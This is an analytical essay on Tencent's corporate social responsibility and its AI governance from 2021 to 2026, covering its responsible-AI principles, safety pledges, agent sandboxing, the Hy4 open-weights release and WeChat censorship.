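The main academic study of these programmes treats them as a response to the state. *Technology for Good?* (Li and Zhang, 2025), published in the journal *Social Media + Society*, combines documentary research with expert interviews to examine how Tencent used corporate social responsibility as regulation tightened. Li and Zhang call the company an "institutional chameleon", meaning that it changes its own organisation to suit its surroundings. Their central case is the new social value unit, along with the practices and language through which Tencent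 tried to strengthen its legitimacy.

Li and Zhang accept that the programmes have brought some social benefits, but they argue that the social value work is increasingly becoming "a new business frontier", in which Tencent uses its vast infrastructure to profit from the social fabric it claims to support.

Tencent's own account supports part of this. In April 2021 the company said it wanted projects that would earn revenue. Writing in 2023, Ma praised a campaign that let customers donate to street cleaners when they paid with Weixin Pay, Tencent's payment service, and noted that it had "enhanced the reputation of Weixin Pay". CarbonX teams will test their work on Tencent Cloud, which Tencent sells. Ma sees it as a strength that a project can serve both society and the company, because a programme that helps the business is more likely to last. Li and Zhang see a contradiction. Their objection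 is reasonable where charities, hospitals or towns come to depend on Tencent's tools, but Tencent's gain hardly matters if a project enables a deaf person to reach an ambulance.

It is harder to establish whether regulation caused the programmes. Documents and expert interviews are good evidence of what a company changed and how it explained the change, but weaker evidence of why it did so. The dates help, since Tencent argues that its commitment is much older than the crackdown.

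In their 2021 letter, the executives traced the company's charitable work back to 2002, when Tencent sent computers to children in mountain areas, and to 2007, when it set up what they called the first charitable foundation started by a Chinese internet company. Tech for Good itself dates from 2017. According to Tencent's *Light Public Good Innovation Challenge*, nearly 3,000 people entered a 2020 contest to build technology for charitable causes, and entries included a project to protect the Chinese white dolphin. Tencent announced its carbon-neutrality plan on 12 January 2021, three months before the first pledge.

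This history is good evidence that Tencent's concern for social good predates April 2021. It does not show that Tencent was free of state pressure before then, since Ma adopted the phrase "Tech for Good" after the freeze on game approvals that TechNode described. The earlier record also consists of charity and a slogan, while the new unit and both 50 billion yuan sums came after the crackdown.

Tencent gave a different reason for the April strategy. Nearly 100 teams and 12,000 employees had received internal awards for their work during the pandemic, and executives said that this had moved and inspired them. They may well have been sincere, but Tencent's ESG report for that year also listed "regulatory tightening" among the changes behind its new approach, and the chairs of the working group wrote that new rules had come in "to correct misbehaviour" across the industry. So the company accepts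 that regulation was part of the reason, and it disagrees with Li and Zhang about how large a part.

Fortune (2021) counted at least $13 billion in pledges from five other Chinese technology bosses, in personal or company money, over eight months of the crackdown. Because Tencent's rivals became generous in the same year, its own giving probably did not come only from its values. Fortune's comparison with 2019 slightly favours Tencent, however, because the only technology entrepreneur among China's ten biggest donors that year was Chen Yidan, a co-founder of Tencent.

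Katayama (2021), a researcher at the NLI Research Institute in Japan, also had a mixed view of the giving campaign. Katayama noted that Tencent had been expanding its charity work since 2007, but thought the larger donations in 2021 showed the influence of the government's push for common prosperity. Tencent also lengthened the campaign from three days to ten that year, so politics cannot explain the whole increase.

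The spending since then fits Li and Zhang's account better than the company's. The recorded amount peaked in 2022, the first full year after the pledges, and fell by more than half by 2024, while adjusted profit almost doubled. If social value were a settled commitment, one would expect spending to grow with the business, or at least hold steady. Unrecorded investments might change this conclusion, and Tencent could resolve the question by publishing a total for each pledge.

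Tencent also made a measurable change to one of its main products that year, though the new unit had little to do with it. In August 2021, shortly after state media had called gaming "spiritual opium", Tencent tightened its limits on children's playing time. By the last quarter, minors were spending 88 per cent less time on its Chinese games than a year earlier, and 73 per cent less money. This was the kind of self-examination Zhou had asked for, but it followed public pressure from the state and cost Tencent fairly little revenue, since minors by then accounted for only 1.5 per cent of what players spent on those games.

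## Tencent's AI rules and whether they bind it, 2021 to 2026

Tencent's rules for AI are broader than its limits on children's gaming, and it is harder to check whether the company follows them. A promise binds a company when it covers specific conduct, outsiders can check that conduct, and the company faces consequences for breaking it.

The first of these rules grew out of ARCC. In 2021 Tencent published a report on explainable AI, which corresponds to "comprehensible" in ARCC. In 2023 it based an AI Data Security Management Policy on ARCC's four principles. The policy is some evidence that ARCC had an effect inside the company, since employees normally have to follow a management policy, unlike a conference speech. But Tencent can rewrite the policy at any time.

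### Five principles in place of four words

In its ESG report of April 2025, Tencent was already writing of "upholding responsible AI principles". It formalised them later that year and published five, which Tencent also lists on its website:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good.
2. Tencent keeps refining how it manages AI risks, including those to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
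3. Tencent looks for risks during development, deployment and operation, and sets "safety red lines".
4. Tencent tells users what its AI can and cannot do, through explanations or labels.
5. Tencent works with others on technical standards and responsible use.

Much of ARCC remains under other names. Fairness used to fall under "available", and privacy and data security under "reliable". The red lines resemble the boundary that developers were told to set under "controllable". The list now covers misuse, which was Ma's main worry in 2018. The promise to work with the rest of the industry is new, as is the mission's place at the top.

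Tencent dropped some of the most demanding parts of ARCC. ARCC said people should be able to challenge an AI's decision and get a remedy. The fourth principle in the newer rules offers users a general account of a system's limits, which would not help someone who wanted to know why an algorithm had blocked their account. Tencent also dropped the requirement that humans keep effective control, the test that benefits should substantially outweigh risks, and the instruction about superintelligence. The phrase "AI should always serve humanity" may be meant to cover all three, but it is much vaguer. Tencent moved access for elderly and disabled people to the report's chapter on digital inclusion.

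The wording has also changed, from what AI should be in ARCC to what Tencent already does in four of the five principles. This is an improvement because a claim that "we have established" a mechanism is either true or false, and the Hong Kong exchange forbids listed companies to publish misleading information. The first principle is still an aspiration, so nobody could prove that an advertising algorithm fails to serve humanity.

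### The committee and the reviews

Tencent now uses AI in more than 700 product use cases. Its AI Technical Committee coordinates technical work across departments, assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Its members are the technical leads for AI in Tencent's business groups. They know the systems well, but they also work for the divisions that want to launch them, and Tencent does not say whether the committee can stop a launch.

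The working group that prepares Tencent's ESG strategy for the board has five special committees. One deals with biodiversity and another with user privacy and data security, but none deals specifically with AI.

Before Tencent launches a model, staff from several departments review its safety and its compliance with regulations. After launch, automated monitoring and manual sampling track its accuracy, stability and fairness, and users can report problems. Tencent also runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. While the system is running, a "security gateway" scans for attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that an AI reads.

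These procedures are sensible and go well beyond anything in ARCC, but they are far less precise than Tencent's security rules. In the same report, Tencent requires its security teams to contain an intrusion within 30 minutes, deal with critical vulnerabilities within two hours and resolve ordinary ones within three days. It sets no comparable deadlines for AI. It also doesn't disclose where its red lines lie, what happens when a system crosses one, how many products its reviewers have held back, or what the red-teamers found.

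Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but that argument is weaker for the red lines themselves. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework with red lines and early warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that copy themselves. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that helped write the framework, reports in its *Special Edition* newsletter that researchers then evaluated 18 leading models against it. If a state-backed Chinese lab can publish its red lines, Tencent probably could too.

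### The pledges of December 2024

Tencent made more specific promises on 24 December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). In the six commitments, the signatories promised to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to have experts red-team their models before each release or update. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, disclose their safety measures, and research the risks of newer technologies such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Tencent's signatory is Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, one of its operating companies.

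An outsider could check some of these commitments, at least with the company's help, such as whether anyone is in charge of AI safety. But there is no penalty for breaking them, and the signatories describe them as self-regulation.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation. In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance launched a public website, but it gave only brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these "relatively generic", without detailed insight into individual companies, so readers could not learn from them what Tencent itself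 does.

At the same time, the organisers broadened the sixth commitment to cover the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, without defining the risks, and added a seventh on international dialogue.

Tencent did not sign the better-known international equivalent, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. The start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

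The two sets of pledges have much in common, including red-teaming and openness about what models can do. They differ mainly on red lines. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to identify the risks they would not accept and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. Companies that signed the Chinese text agreed only to "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

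Signing the Seoul pledges would not have proved much by itself. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The Chinese pledges are unenforceable, but they may matter more than their wording suggests, because the ministry behind CAICT has power over the companies that sign. They may also lead to law, since Singer points out that a voluntary pledge the same industry alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 later fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

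### Who can check, and what follows a breach

The table sets these texts beside two others, Tencent Cloud's ISO certificate and China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

| Text | Conduct it names | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech for Good mission | Using technology for good | Nobody conclusively, since people disagree about what is good | Criticism |
| Responsible AI Principles | Managing listed risks, setting red lines, telling users about limits | Users, for what Tencent tells them; mainly Tencent for the rest | No stated penalty |
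| AI Safety Commitments | Naming a safety leader, testing before release, disclosing safety measures | CAICT, from what companies send it; the public, from general summaries | No stated penalty, though officials could apply pressure |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Running a documented system for managing AI at Tencent Cloud | Auditors from the certification body | Possible loss of the certificate |
| AI labelling rules | Putting visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | Regulators, and anyone who spots a missing label | Action by regulators under existing laws |

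ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, kept records and followed its own procedures. Failing the audit could lose Tencent business, because customers may insist on the certificate. However, a company can manage a risky model in an orderly way and still pass. The certificate also belongs to Tencent Cloud, so it doesn't show how the teams behind WeChat or the games use AI.

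The labelling rules are the only text in the table that clearly meets all three tests. Since September 2025 they have required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a label people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Tencent says it applies both, and that it also puts prominent labels on content it suspects is AI-generated. These duties come from the state, which had already required labels in the 2022 deepfake rules after Tencent urged regulators not to rush. They are also narrow, because labelling a video as synthetic doesn't make it accurate or make the model behind it safe.

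### Agents and the Hy4 model

Ma's most recent reported remarks on the mission are mostly about access. In August 2026 a social media account published what it said was an internal speech by Ma, Tencent's chief executive, under the slogan "people-oriented, AI for good". Tencent had not released the text, so the wording may not be exact. In this version, Ma named equality, broad access and safety as the core of the mission. Ma called WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, the most direct example of that idea in a consumer product, and wanted it to prepare the way for agents throughout mini programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat.

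Putting agents in front of more than a billion people makes the rules for them more important, because agents can take actions as well as answer questions. Tencent vice president Zhu Dianjun explained the company's approach at a government-organised forum in Jinan on 15 September 2026, saying that responsibility for safety grows with a model's abilities. He said agents should be visible, controllable, trustworthy and traceable.

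"Controllable" means more here than it did in ARCC. Zhu described a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can access and blocks abnormal operations as they happen. Tencent grants an agent permission for each tool separately and records what the agent does. Tencent also offers these controls as products to other companies, and Zhu presented no test results for them.

Tencent's newest language model, Hy4, is a better test of its promises because outsiders could check whether the company kept them. When Tencent (2026) launched the model on 4 November 2026, it promised to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "in the coming days", along with "system cards", which are documents about a model's abilities and safety. It said the release would focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. Tencent kept the promise, although it took 16 days. The weights came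 out on 20 November with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

Tencent also cut back the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) goes further and says Tencent "stripped out" hacking capabilities. The first account is safer to believe, because reducing training data does not guarantee that an ability is gone. Either way, the decision probably made Hy4 less useful to people who defend computer systems, since they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is perhaps the clearest case of Tencent holding back an AI product for safety, and it counts in favour of the company's account of its mission.

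Tencent also said that Hy4's biological capabilities were well below high-risk thresholds. At the time, its chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, was warning that AI would soon reach a critical point in biology, with risks of bioweapons and new pandemics. Tencent's statement implies that it measured the model against some threshold, and such a threshold is closer to a usable red line than anything in the five principles. How reassuring the statement is depends on who set the threshold and how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers.

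*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an outside assessment that compares model families using capability and safety scores, is less comforting. It found that the biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply over a year, while the GPT and Claude families stayed consistently low. This does not contradict Tencent, since its claim is about one model rather than the whole family, and a risk can rise quickly and remain below a high threshold, but it is a good reason to want the details.

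Releasing the weights also weakens most of the safeguards in the ESG report. Anyone may download Hy4, modify it and use it commercially, and Tencent supplies resources for training it further. The company can't monitor copies on other people's computers, put its security gateway in front of them or recall them. Limits on training data still affect downloaded copies, so they suit an open release, but a skilled developer could add back some of the missing knowledge. The AI Safety Commitments call for "appropriate safety measures" in open-source work but let each company decide what is appropriate.

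### Ratings, and WeChat

Outside ratings of Tencent as a whole disagree, partly because they measure different things. MSCI, a financial research company, raised Tencent's ESG rating from BBB to A in October 2025. The scale runs from CCC to AAA and is meant to show investors how well a company manages social and environmental risks to its finances, compared with others in its industry. A higher rating suggests that Tencent manages those risks better, but it is little evidence of whether a particular AI product is safe.

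Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on what they publish about privacy, freedom of expression and governance, gave Tencent 25 per cent in 2022, tying it for last place. The method can underrate a company that behaves better than it discloses, and Chinese companies have little freedom to reveal what officials ask of them, but users can't rely on protections that a company doesn't disclose. The score predates the five principles.

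EOS, which advises investors and talks to companies on their behalf, engaged with Tencent from 2019 to 2023 and recorded both progress and shortcomings. It could question the company directly, so it may have learned things that aren't in public documents. Tencent checked the facts in the resulting case study, which should make it more accurate but also gave the company some influence over it.

None of Tencent's AI rules deals with censorship on WeChat, which is the hardest case for its "Tech for Good" mission. In 2020 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that WeChat analysed files and images sent between accounts registered outside China, and used them to build up the censorship it applied to accounts registered in China. Tencent replied that content shared between its international users is private. The promise to prevent "misuse" doesn't settle whether this censorship is acceptable,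 because the principles don't define the word and the same tools can catch a fraudster or a critic of the government.

Tencent's researchers are not well placed to object because the company can take down their work, as it did with one researcher's article in 2021. This makes their institute a weak check on Tencent.

Tencent set up a group-wide Personal Information Protection Committee in 2025. It says it endorses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, both of which protect freedom of expression, and that it follows applicable laws. In mainland China those laws require platforms to censor, so Tencent cannot fully honour both commitments there.
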